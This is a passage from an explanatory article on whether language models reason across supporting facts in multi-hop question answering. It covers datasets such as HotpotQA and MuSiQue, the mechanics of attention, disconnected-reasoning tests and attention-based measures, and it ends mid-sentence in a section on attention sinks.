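# Attention to supporting facts as evidence of multi-hop reasoning in question answering

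## Multi-hop questions, supporting facts and attention

Multi-hop questions require two or more separate facts to answer, usually from different passages of text. Researchers in natural language processing use them to test whether a language model can reason over a text or can only look things up in it. Some datasets include labels for the supporting facts, which are the sentences or passages that an answer should rest on. Researchers can use these labels to measure how much of a model's attention goes to the supporting facts. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another inside the model. Researchers often find that more attention goes to the supporting facts when the answer is right, which may suggest, but does not prove, that the model reasoned from one fact to the next.

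*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the best-known datasets, illustrates the task with a question about the Seattle rock group Mother Love Bone: which band had the member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out played in earlier? Answering it requires two Wikipedia paragraphs, paraphrased below.

| No. | Paragraph | Content | Marked as supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
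| 1 | Return to Olympus | This is the one album that Malfunkshun, an alternative rock band, made | Yes |
| 2 | Return to Olympus | It appeared after the band's break-up and after the death in 1990 of its singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone | Yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam put the songs together and issued the album on his own label | No |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The group was an American rock band from Seattle, founded in 1987 | Yes |
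| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | No |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped lift it to the top of the local scene | Yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of the debut album, "Apple" | Yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out some months later | No |

The intended reasoning starts at sentence 7, which says that Wood died just before the release of "Apple". Sentence 6 gives his full name, Andrew Wood. Sentence 2 identifies him as the singer of a band that had split up, and sentence 1 gives that band's name, Malfunkshun, which is the answer. Wood is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one supporting fact to the next. The question does not name him, so a reader has to identify him to reach the answer. Researchers call the two marked paragraphs gold documents. The one about *Return to Olympus*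 is the last-hop document because it completes the chain and contains the answer, even though it appears first on the page.

A hop is the use of one such fact to reach the answer. The number of hops therefore depends on what counts as one fact, and usage varies. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and attribute large differences between datasets to this. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts hops by the number of contexts a reader has to move between, rather than the number of inference steps. By that count, the Mother Love Bone question has two hops, one for each paragraph, even though the route above uses four sentences.

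It is also a bridge question, because the reader must find the bridge entity before starting the second lookup. A comparison question, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", names both entities. The article on Jordan doesn't help the reader find the article on Bryant, so the reader looks up each man separately and then compares the two numbers. A model can therefore attend heavily to both articles, as the question requires, without reasoning from one fact to the next.

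This matters for averages over HotpotQA. By the count in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), about 80% of its questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparisons, which sounds like a dataset made mostly of chains. But when Yang and colleagues sorted 100 evaluation questions by hand, only 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then ask something about it. Another 6 used a bridge entity to infer a property of something else, and 27 were comparisons. In 15 more, the reader had to find the one entity that meets two conditions, as in "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One can solve that by listing the former Pirates, listing the people with the nickname and taking the overlap, in either order. (Six of the remaining questions needed only one paragraph, two had no answer, and two were of other kinds.)

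### Four datasets and how their labels came about

bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks, is the oldest of the four datasets that matter most here. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated it with a simulation in the style of a text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. The program turns each event into a short sentence, then produces a question whose answer follows from the state of the simulated world. It also outputs the relevant statements, so the labels don't depend on an annotator's judgement. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 require one, two and three supporting facts. In the sample story for task 2, John is in the playground and picks up a football while Bob goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. The two sentences about John give the answer. Stories get much longer as facts are added, averaging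 6, 15.5 and 51.9 sentences for the three tasks according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024). The labels are clean, but the simulated world is very small, with a vocabulary of about 150 words and, typically, four characters, six places and three objects.

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, which were either connected by a hyperlink or taken from a list of similar things. The workers wrote a question that needed both paragraphs, answered it, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. They produced 112,779 usable questions. In the usual test setting, the two gold paragraphs are shuffled among eight distractors, which are passages that the answer does not need. A search program chooses the distractors from Wikipedia for the words they share with the question, so they tend to look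 relevant. The labels do not put the marked sentences in order or include intermediate answers, so nothing in the data identifies Andrew Wood as the link.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, agreed with earlier critics that identifying supporting facts, a yes-or-no classification of each sentence, cannot test reasoning. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions that a program generated from templates using Wikidata, a database of structured statements about the things Wikipedia covers. Each question comes with both marked supporting sentences and the statements that lead to its answer, given as triples of subject, property and object.

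One question from Ho and colleagues asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The first triple gives the 6th Earl as the father of the 7th, and the second gives the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. The 6th Earl is the bridge entity. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that a phrase like "paternal grandfather" combines two relations into one, so the wording contains no clue to him. Ho and colleagues also checked that the first paragraph mentioned the bridge entity and did not contain the answer. Some of their questions combine bridging and comparison. For example, answering whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first requires finding two bridge entities and comparing their birth dates, which takes four gold paragraphs.

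Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, joining two questions whenever the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Each single-hop question already had a paragraph and an answer, so the dataset has a gold paragraph, a sub-question and an intermediate answer for every hop. Crowd workers only had to check the links and phrase the chain as one natural question.

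*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the format, in which a later sub-question can refer to an earlier answer by a numbered placeholder, making the dependence between hops explicit. Each hop doesn't always depend on the one before it. To learn when the first McDonald's opened in the country where the village of Horndean lies, a reader needs both the company and the country before the last step, but can look them up in either order.

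Trivedi and colleagues also filtered the pairs, because there was evidence that models could solve many older multi-hop questions by shortcuts. They deleted the earlier answer from the later sub-question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer that sub-question too well. MuSiQue has 24,814 answerable questions. Researchers were still using both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA in the autumn of 2026.

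| Dataset | Unit marked | Hops | Size of context | Order of the hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, tasks 1 to 3 | Sentence | 1, 2 and 3 | 6, 15.5 and 51.9 sentences on average | A list of facts, without intermediate answers |
| HotpotQA | Sentence | 2 | 10 paragraphs | Not given |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Sentence, plus triples | 2 or 4 | 10 paragraphs | Given by the triples, for questions with a bridge |
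| MuSiQue | Paragraph | 2 to 4 | 20 paragraphs | Given by the sub-questions |

The bAbI entry depends on how one interprets the list of supporting facts. In *Structured Attention Networks*, Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017) treated the list as an ordered sequence and gave a model credit only for recovering that exact sequence.

### What a label leaves open

Marking sentences as supporting facts is a claim about the text, that these sentences together are enough to reach the answer. There is decent evidence for this claim. Yang and colleagues gave their baseline system only the marked sentences instead of all ten paragraphs, and its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 58.3 to 67.0.

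The Mother Love Bone labels cast doubt on whether every marked sentence is necessary. Sentence 4, on where and when the group formed, contributes only the fact that it was a band. Sentence 2 alone links Wood to Mother Love Bone and reports his death. Someone who had only the *Return to Olympus* paragraph would know that a singer who later joined Mother Love Bone had died, and that his earlier band was Malfunkshun. Unless a second member of the group had also died, that is enough to answer the question without using the clue about "Apple". Three of the five marked sentences serve only to check a detail.

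Annotators do not fully agree on which sentences are supporting facts. For 1,000 questions, Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers supply answers and supporting facts, then compared the original worker's response with the closest match among them. The answers were identical for 83.6% of the questions, but the sets of supporting sentences were identical for only 61.5%. The sets overlapped with an F1 of about 90, so most of those that differed must have done so by only a sentence or so. A model that ignores one marked sentence may therefore still match what another annotator would have marked.

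The labels can also miss passages that contain the same information as the marked ones, and Trivedi and colleagues describe annotations of supporting paragraphs in earlier work as potentially incomplete. A large language model may also have learned about Malfunkshun in training and need neither paragraph. Researchers call knowledge acquired this way parametric knowledge. Even in bAbI, where the labels are correct by construction, Kim and colleagues observed that selecting only the first or the last fact correctly was enough on many tasks.

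Most importantly, an annotator or a program assigned the labels by looking at the text before any model ran, so they cannot show how a given model reached its answer. This is also true of MuSiQue, whose sub-questions give a complete sequence of reasoning steps, but only the sequence its builders had in mind. To find out what a model did with the text, researchers have to look inside it, and they usually start with attention.

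### How attention works

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention step first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, so each token keeps its earlier content while gaining more.

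An attention head is one of several units that do this reading in parallel within a layer. It multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second. The value is what it then receives. For token *i* drawing on token *j*, the attention weight is

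$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors and *d* is the number of components in each. The dot product of a query and a key is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of *d* keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make training harder. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at token *i* is then the weighted sum of the value vectors:

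$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The attention weights at one token always sum to 1, so they are relative. When no token is relevant, a head's weight still has to go somewhere, often to an attention sink such as the first token of the input. A fall in the weight on sentence 7 may mean only that some other token's score went up.

The other consequence is that a weight doesn't measure how much information a token contributes. Suppose the token with weight 0.67 has a value vector of length 0.1 and the token with weight 0.24 has one of length 3. The first adds a vector of length 0.07 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.7, so the token with the smaller weight contributes about ten times as much.

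Transformers also have many attention heads. The original had stacks of six layers with eight heads per attention step. The models examined in *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) include Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers of 28 heads (784 in total), and Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads (1,024). Each head has its own set of weights at every token, so to say that a model "attended to sentence 7", researchers have to combine hundreds of separate distributions into one and decide which heads, layers and reading tokens to include.

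Most of today's language models also have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the formula, the mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. This makes the order of the passages matter for multi-hop questions. Huang and colleagues show a case in which the chain runs from the tenth document in the context to the fifth. Tokens in the fifth document can't draw on the tenth in a model with a causal mask, but they can in Flan-T5, whose encoder attends in both directions.

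The Mother Love Bone paragraphs have the same awkward arrangement in the order above. The chain begins in the second paragraph and ends in the first, so the tokens of sentence 2 cannot attend to sentence 7, though the reverse is possible. If the question and answer come after both paragraphs, their tokens can attend to all the sentences.

Stacked layers add a further complication. In the first layer, a head reads vectors that each represent only their own token. From the second layer on, each vector also contains information from other tokens, and this mixing builds up with each layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, conclude that it makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measures the mixing in one model. Through the first three layers, each input token was still the largest single contributor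 to the vector at its own position. This was no longer true for 18% of tokens by the sixth layer, and for 30% in the last two layers. Even when other tokens contributed more, however, one could often still recover the original token's identity from the vector.

With the paragraphs in the order above, "Wood" in sentence 7 could receive information from "Andrew Wood" in sentence 2 in an early layer, including some information about the name Malfunkshun. If the answer token then puts a large weight on "Wood" in sentence 7 some layers later, a researcher adding up weights by paragraph would credit the Mother Love Bone paragraph, even though some of the information originally came from the other paragraph. Whether a particular model does this has to be tested in another way, because the weights at the answer token cannot show it.

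### Three claims about attention to supporting facts

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- Attention falls on the supporting facts, in the sense that they get more of it than the distractors do.
- More attention to the supporting facts goes with correct answers.
- The model uses one supporting fact to find or use the next.

Only the last of these is multi-hop reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues call this connected reasoning and require each step to depend on the output of the steps before it. In disconnected reasoning, a model finds facts or candidate answers independently of each other and merely pools the results.

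A model can attend to the right sentences without connecting them. "Mother Love Bone" occurs in the question and in both gold paragraphs, so a head that only matches phrases would put weight on both paragraphs. The model could then pick the other band mentioned nearby that shares a singer with Mother Love Bone, and answer correctly without establishing who died before "Apple" was released.

Huang and colleagues report a link between attention and correctness in models answering MuSiQue questions. This is stronger evidence than attention alone because it relates what happens inside the model to how well it performs. But the last-hop document normally contains the answer, so almost any method of getting the answer from the text, including guesswork, has to draw on that document and will tend to draw on it more when it succeeds. One would therefore expect the correlation whether or not the model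 uses a bridge.

Some systems were designed to step from one fact to another. The memory network that Weston and colleagues tried on bAbI first chose the sentence that best matched the question, then chose a second that best matched the question and the first sentence together. A transformer has no component dedicated to this step. If it connects two facts, the connection has to form somewhere among its layers and heads. This may happen between tokens of the two passages, well before any answer token is involved, in which case the attention weights at the answer may barely reflect it.

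The claim about connection does lead to a prediction. Suppose sentences 6 and 7 named a different musician as the frontman who died, and a third paragraph gave that musician's earlier band. A model that uses "Apple" to identify the dead musician and then finds his earlier band would answer with the band in the third paragraph. A model that matches phrases would still answer Malfunkshun, quite possibly while attending to all the right sentences.

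## Correct answers without connecting the facts

A model that reads only one paragraph at a time cannot use a name from a supporting fact in one paragraph to find the next fact in another. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built such a model from BERT, an early Google transformer, and found that it did almost as well on HotpotQA as the best systems of the day. Its F1 was 67.08, and the best score in their comparison was 69.76. BERT read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, and each time produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer was the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

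People can also answer multi-hop questions without connecting the facts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the paragraph that contains the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other gold paragraph, which the questions supposedly require. The students reached an F1 of 82.06, only about five points below the 87.37 reached by a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

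To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted another 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What it takes to answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor | 27% |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offers the right kind of answer | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell" | 35% |
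| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, whom the question also describes as the father of modern American shipbuilding | 26% |
| One sentence, which contains everything | The release date of an album by Poison | 8% |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The "Kiss and Tell" question is meant to make a reader identify Shirley Temple from the film and then find the office she held. But only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Whether the question needs two hops therefore depends on the distractors. Wikipedia as a whole has many such actresses, so a reader searching all of it would need the film.

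Better distractors were hard to find. When Min and colleagues used paragraphs that their own model mistook for the answer paragraph, the model's F1 dropped to 46.84, but it recovered to 60.10 after they retrained the model on similar distractors. The exception was comparison questions that need both paragraphs, on which the model did little better than chance.

### The DiRe condition

The single-paragraph model proves that shortcuts exist, but a model that reads all ten paragraphs together might not use them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) proposed a way to estimate how much any given model could be relying on disconnected reasoning (DiRe).

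One example is the question "Which country became independent when the Cold War started?" One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent that year. A model that connects the facts takes the year from the first and uses it to select the second. A model that doesn't connect them looks separately for a sentence about the start of the Cold War and a sentence about a country becoming independent. If the context contains just one of each, this model finds both supporting facts and the right answer without using the year.

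The test needs no access to the inside of the model. For a question with two supporting facts, it works like this:

1. Remove the second fact from the context and run the model. Record its answer, its confidence in that answer, and the facts it picks out as supporting.
2. Put the second fact back, remove the first, and run the model again.
3. Pool the two outputs. For the answer, keep whichever of the two has the higher confidence. For the supporting facts, take the union of the two sets.
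4. Compare the pooled output with the correct one. If they match, the model meets the DiRe condition, because it can get there without ever having both facts in front of it.

The disconnected reader in the example still answers "India" when the Cold War sentence is missing. The pooled answer is right as long as the reader is less confident in the answer it gives when the India sentence is missing.

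With more than two supporting facts, the test covers every way of dividing them into two non-empty groups. For *n* facts there are

$$2^{n-1} - 1$$

such splits. Each fact can go on either side, which makes 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the sides changes nothing, so half of these are duplicates, and one of the remaining arrangements leaves a side empty. That gives 1 split for two facts, 3 for three and 7 for four. The model meets the condition if pooling works for any one of them. This matters because a model may connect two facts out of three and simply add the third, which only some of the splits would reveal.

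For each question, Trivedi and colleagues took the lower of the model's ordinary score and its pooled score as the part that disconnected reasoning can account for. They credited the rest of the ordinary score to multi-fact reasoning. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points came from multi-fact reasoning. A much simpler recurrent network got roughly as many points from multi-fact reasoning. When the score also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet led the simpler model by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from multi-fact reasoning. As a check, they tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its pooled score nearly equalled its ordinary score, as expected for a model that cannot connect paragraphs.

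The 17.5 figure calls for caution. A model that can reach "India" by pooling may still connect the two facts when it has both, and removing a fact may change how it behaves. The test is also unfair to a model that already knows when the Cold War began, because it can use the date properly without the sentence. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The other 54.4 points may therefore include some connected reasoning, but they are not evidence of it.

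### Noticing that a fact is missing

One can test for disconnected reasoning by removing the Cold War sentence. If the model never used that sentence to choose the India sentence, it should still choose the India sentence. It will replace the removed sentence with the next best match, such as a sentence about a war that started in 1950, without detecting the mismatch between 1950 and 1947.

Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a harder task, the contrastive support sufficiency test. Each two-fact question comes in three versions. Two lack one supporting fact each, and the third lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so that all three contexts contain the same number of paragraphs. The model has to label the first two as insufficient and the third as sufficient. If any label is wrong, the model scores zero for the question. Otherwise, it receives the score for its answer to the third version.

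An XLNet model trained specifically to use disconnected reasoning reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original HotpotQA and 40.7 on the new task. Scoring questions in groups of three barely lowered the results when each version was missing only a distractor, so the grouping itself explains little of the new task's added difficulty. Annotators found distractors that could stand in for a missing supporting paragraph in only 2 of 115 questions, so the "insufficient" labels are mostly correct.

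A score of 40.7 is still high for a model that connects no facts. A model can also pass tests of this type by detecting the surface traces that deleting a passage leaves in the text. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated these traces in *ChainCheck*. Using features such as length and word overlap with the question, their simple classifier separated complete sets of MuSiQue passages from sets with a hop removed with an AUC of 0.922, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

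Changing the bridge entity's name in the later passage breaks the chain without deleting any passage. With this edit, the classifier's score fell to 0.568. However, the edit itself can be detected. Han and colleagues had a language model rate how probable the text of each passage was in HotpotQA questions edited this way. The model rated one passage at a time and so never saw the chain, but its ratings alone identified the intact sets with an AUC of 0.997. A model can therefore detect broken chains very accurately without connecting the facts in different passages.

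### Lists of supporting facts

Some systems name supporting facts along with their answers, which looks like more direct evidence. In *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) trained PathFid on HotpotQA to write the titles of the passages it selects, then the numbers of the supporting sentences in each, and finally the answer. Its answers were more accurate when the sentences it listed matched the labeled ones more closely. Accuracy was lowest, at about 30% for bridge questions and 10% for comparison questions, when none of the listed sentences was correct. Yavuz and colleagues interpret this as indirect evidence that the answers depend on the listed facts.

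But pooling can produce the list of supporting facts as well as the answer. The XLNet that Trivedi and colleagues trained for disconnected reasoning identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7, although it never had both gold paragraphs in one context. PathFid, which had all the passages available, scored 85.7 on sentences. The correlation between correct lists and correct answers is also to be expected, because the sentence that contains the answer is usually a supporting fact, and a model that misses it tends to get both wrong.

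PathFid often answered correctly without correctly listing the supporting sentences. On bridge questions with three supporting sentences, 63.1% of its answers were exactly right, but only 30.7% of its lists matched the labels exactly. With five or more supporting sentences, the figures were 65.0% and 3.8%. In both groups, most of the right answers came with a list that differed from the labels. Some of these lists may have been off by only one sentence, and some labels mark sentences that merely confirm a detail.

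Yavuz and colleagues include the "Kiss and Tell" question among their examples. PathFid listed the sentence about Shirley Temple playing Corliss Archer, then the sentence about her public offices, and answered that she was Chief of Protocol of the United States. This output looks just like a two-step chain, but it would look the same if PathFid had found the two sentences independently. Min and colleagues used the same question to illustrate how a reader can skip the first step.

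A model can also give a correct answer with a full written explanation that is faulty. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had people check 2,598 responses from three models to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The models answered 2,114 correctly, but only 1,914 responses had reasoning in which the evidence supported every step and the steps led to the submitted answer. At least 200 correct answers therefore came with reasoning that failed one or both of these requirements. In 28 cases the reasoning addressed the wrong target or did not establish the model's answer.

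### What a disconnected reader would attend to

In the Cold War example, a disconnected reader could attend to both supporting sentences and answer correctly, just as a phrase-matching model could with the Mother Love Bone question. The disconnected reader's attention weights could look the same as those of a model that used the year to connect the two sentences.

Removing the Cold War sentence should make the two models behave differently, because only the model that used the year loses its basis for choosing India over any other country in the context. One can test attention the same way, by removing the first-hop document and measuring whether attention to the last-hop document changes.

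But attention weights are relative, so removing any sentence frees up weight for the others, and the weight on the India sentence may rise even if the model does not connect the facts. A fair control is to remove a distractor of similar length. If removing the other fact changes attention more than the control does, the two facts interact somewhere in the model, though not necessarily through the year. Trivedi and colleagues note the same limit in their sufficiency test, which encourages a model to combine the facts but cannot show that it does so meaningfully.

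The same caution applies to answers. *XHotpotQA* (2026) defines the gain from the complete chain as the model's score with both gold paragraphs minus its best score with either one alone or with neither. A positive gain is evidence that the model benefits from both hops, but, as the paper warns, it does not prove that the model's internal reasoning follows them.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

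MuSiQue came out a year after the DiRe test, from largely the same group, and was designed to address these failures. It does this mainly by filtering out sub-questions that don't need the earlier answer. For example, one question asks about the currency used where Billy Giles died. If only one paragraph in the context mentioned a currency, a model could answer "What currency is used in ___?" without working out where he died.

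Trivedi and colleagues also chose distractors that are harder to tell apart from the gold paragraphs, and limited the overlap between training and test questions so that models could not succeed by memorising parts of them. They made an unanswerable version of each question by removing necessary evidence, which applies the idea of the sufficiency test. But Han and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,328 documents behind the validation questions also occur in the training set, and that only 58.9% of those questions share no document with it.

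A model that reads one paragraph at a time had an answer F1 of 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without the filter, it would have had 59.2, close to its 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Shortcuts in current models

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took questions that a model answered correctly with the full context, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, and measured how often this prevented a correct answer, which they call the behavioral necessity rate. Deleting background text of similar length, as a control, hardly affected accuracy. The last column of the table gives the average rate over the three models, next to the older results for disconnected reasoning.

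| Dataset | Answer F1 of a one-paragraph model | Answer F1 from disconnected reasoning | Deletions that prevented a correct answer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 68.8 | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 63.4 | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 37.8 | 27.4% |

MuSiQue comes out best on all three measures, but even there, nearly three deletions in four left the answer intact.

Disconnected reasoning alone cannot explain rates this low. On a two-hop bridge question, a disconnected reader that relied only on the text would answer correctly without the first-hop document but fail without the last-hop document, which normally contains the answer, giving a rate of about 50%. The rate for HotpotQA is a third of this, so the models must often have answered correctly after the evidence containing the answer was removed. Tao and colleagues suggest that a model can do without a missing hop by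 recalling the answer from training, finding it in text that the labels don't cover, or exploiting surface cues. On comparison questions, a model can also guess between the two names.

Models seem to answer few multi-hop questions from memory alone. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), accuracy on MuSiQue fell to near zero when models were given only the question, and Han and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B could answer just 3.5% of their MuSiQue test questions this way. But these tests require a model to recall every fact in the chain, whereas after a single deletion it has to recall only one. If someone deletes the paragraph on Northern Ireland's currency, a model can still read that Giles died in Belfast and that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and it very likely knows that the currency is the pound sterling. It would then have connected three facts, one of them from parametric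 knowledge. A low necessity rate therefore does not necessarily mean a lack of reasoning, but it does undermine the assumption that a correct answer depends on all the marked passages.

In other cases, the model uses a plain shortcut. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a model that was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It correctly answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph that describes Greenfield, Indiana, as the seat of that county. When asked where Dismore was born, however, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had evidently found the county by matching the word "county" rather than by identifying his birthplace.

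To block both memory and matching, Yun and colleagues rewrote the evidence for MuSiQue questions around fictional entities and added false chains that branch off at each hop. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact-match accuracy fell from 54.86% to 40.25%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the fictional entities alone lowered accuracy from 34.96% to 24.77%, and the false chains lowered it further to 19.30%. Unfamiliar names and extra paragraphs also make a question harder for a reader who does connect the facts, so these drops don't show how many answers had depended on shortcuts.

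Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the deletion test on questions they have rebuilt. They also replace the entities with invented ones and add complete paths to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A reader who looks only for a museum finds two and has to use the family relationship to choose between them.

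On 790 MuSiQue questions rebuilt in this way, deleting one hop prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time, up from 27.4% on the originals. With the full context, the three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. These scores are much better evidence of connected reasoning than scores on the original questions, because a model would not reach them by picking out a museum by type. About two thirds of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing path.

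## How attention to supporting facts is measured

Measuring attention requires access to the attention weights inside a model, whereas deletion tests use only its answers. With a context of 3,000 tokens, the 784 heads of Qwen2.5 7B produce about 2.35 million attention weights for each token of the answer, which researchers reduce to a few numbers. Their methods differ so much that the same weights can suggest that the model focused on the supporting facts or that it mostly ignored them.

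Researchers have to choose which tokens' attention weights to count. For the Mother Love Bone question, they could use the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the answer "Malfunkshun", the words of the question, or every token the model writes before it answers. A causal model predicts each token from the position before it. If it answers immediately, the weights at the last token of the prompt help produce the start of the answer, while the weights at the answer's own tokens help predict what comes next. By then "Malfunkshun" is already in the text, and some heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found such heads in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. A head like this would attend to sentence 1, which contains the name, even if the model had guessed the answer.

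Measuring attention only from the last token of the prompt may miss a bridge entity that the model identified earlier, while processing the question. In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B read passages followed by a question, then ranked the entities in the passages by how much a few selected attention heads drew on them. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, the third bridge entity was in the top five 85.0% of the time when the ranking used every word of the question, but only 36.2% of the time when it used just the last token.

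Another choice is how to combine heads. Averaging can hide a specialised head. If one of the 28 heads in a layer puts 0.9 of its weight on a document and the others put none there, the average is only 0.03. Taking the maximum preserves that head's signal, but with 784 heads, at least one will probably put a high weight on almost any given document, relevant or not. A compromise is to pick a few heads using separate examples. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, tried this on pretrained models with a multi-hop task the models could solve. Attention pooled over all heads missed the chain of facts, but single heads chosen on other examples recovered most of it.

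### Grouped attention and the IC score

Huang and colleagues start by dividing the text into blocks: the instructions, the question, each document, and the model's output. For layer *l* and head *h*, the grouped attention from block *X* to block *Y* is

$$\mathrm{GA}_{l,h}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{y \in Y} a^{l,h}_{xy}$$

where |*X*| is the number of tokens in *X*. The formula adds up the weights on all the tokens of *Y* and averages the result over the tokens of *X*. The values for all the blocks that *X* can attend to therefore sum to 1, just as the weights at one token do.

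The information contribution (IC) score of a document *d* in layer *l* is the average grouped attention from the answer tokens *A* to that document, over all the heads *H* in the layer:

$$\mathrm{IC}_l(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\sum_{a \in A}\mathrm{GA}_{l,h}(a,d)$$

If the answer is one token and a layer's two heads put 0.30 and 0.10 of their weight on a document, the document's IC score in that layer is 0.20. Each document has a score in each layer, so researchers can compare the first-hop and last-hop documents.

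Because the score is a sum over the document's tokens, it favours long documents. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives a 200-token document twice the score of a 100-token one. Dividing by the document's length would fix this, but it would also lower the score of a long document in which the head picks out the right word.

Huang and colleagues relate correct answers to the peak IC score, which is the largest score that any document in the context receives. Calculating it requires no labels, and the document with the peak can be a distractor. The formula gives IC scores between 0 and 1, but the median peaks they report are 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones. They don't state how they rescaled the scores, so readers can compare these medians with each other but can't treat them as shares of attention.

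An invented head shows how much depends on the choice of score. Suppose that at the answer token it has these weights:

| Where the weight goes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Attention sink | 0.60 |
| Local window (the most recent tokens) | 0.20 |
| Gold documents | 0.12 |
| Distractors | 0.08 |

The head strongly favours gold documents over distractors, even though its raw share on the gold documents is only 12%. If there are 2 gold documents and 18 distractors, all equally long, each gold document gets 0.06 of the attention and each distractor about 0.004, a ratio of 13.5. Most of the head's remaining weight is on tokens outside the documents.

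### What attention sinks do

Sinks take up so much attention that any measure has to deal with them somehow. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gives a standard way to measure their strength. For a text of *T* tokens, one first averages the attention that position *j* receives from itself and all later tokens, separately for each head. The strength of the sink is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

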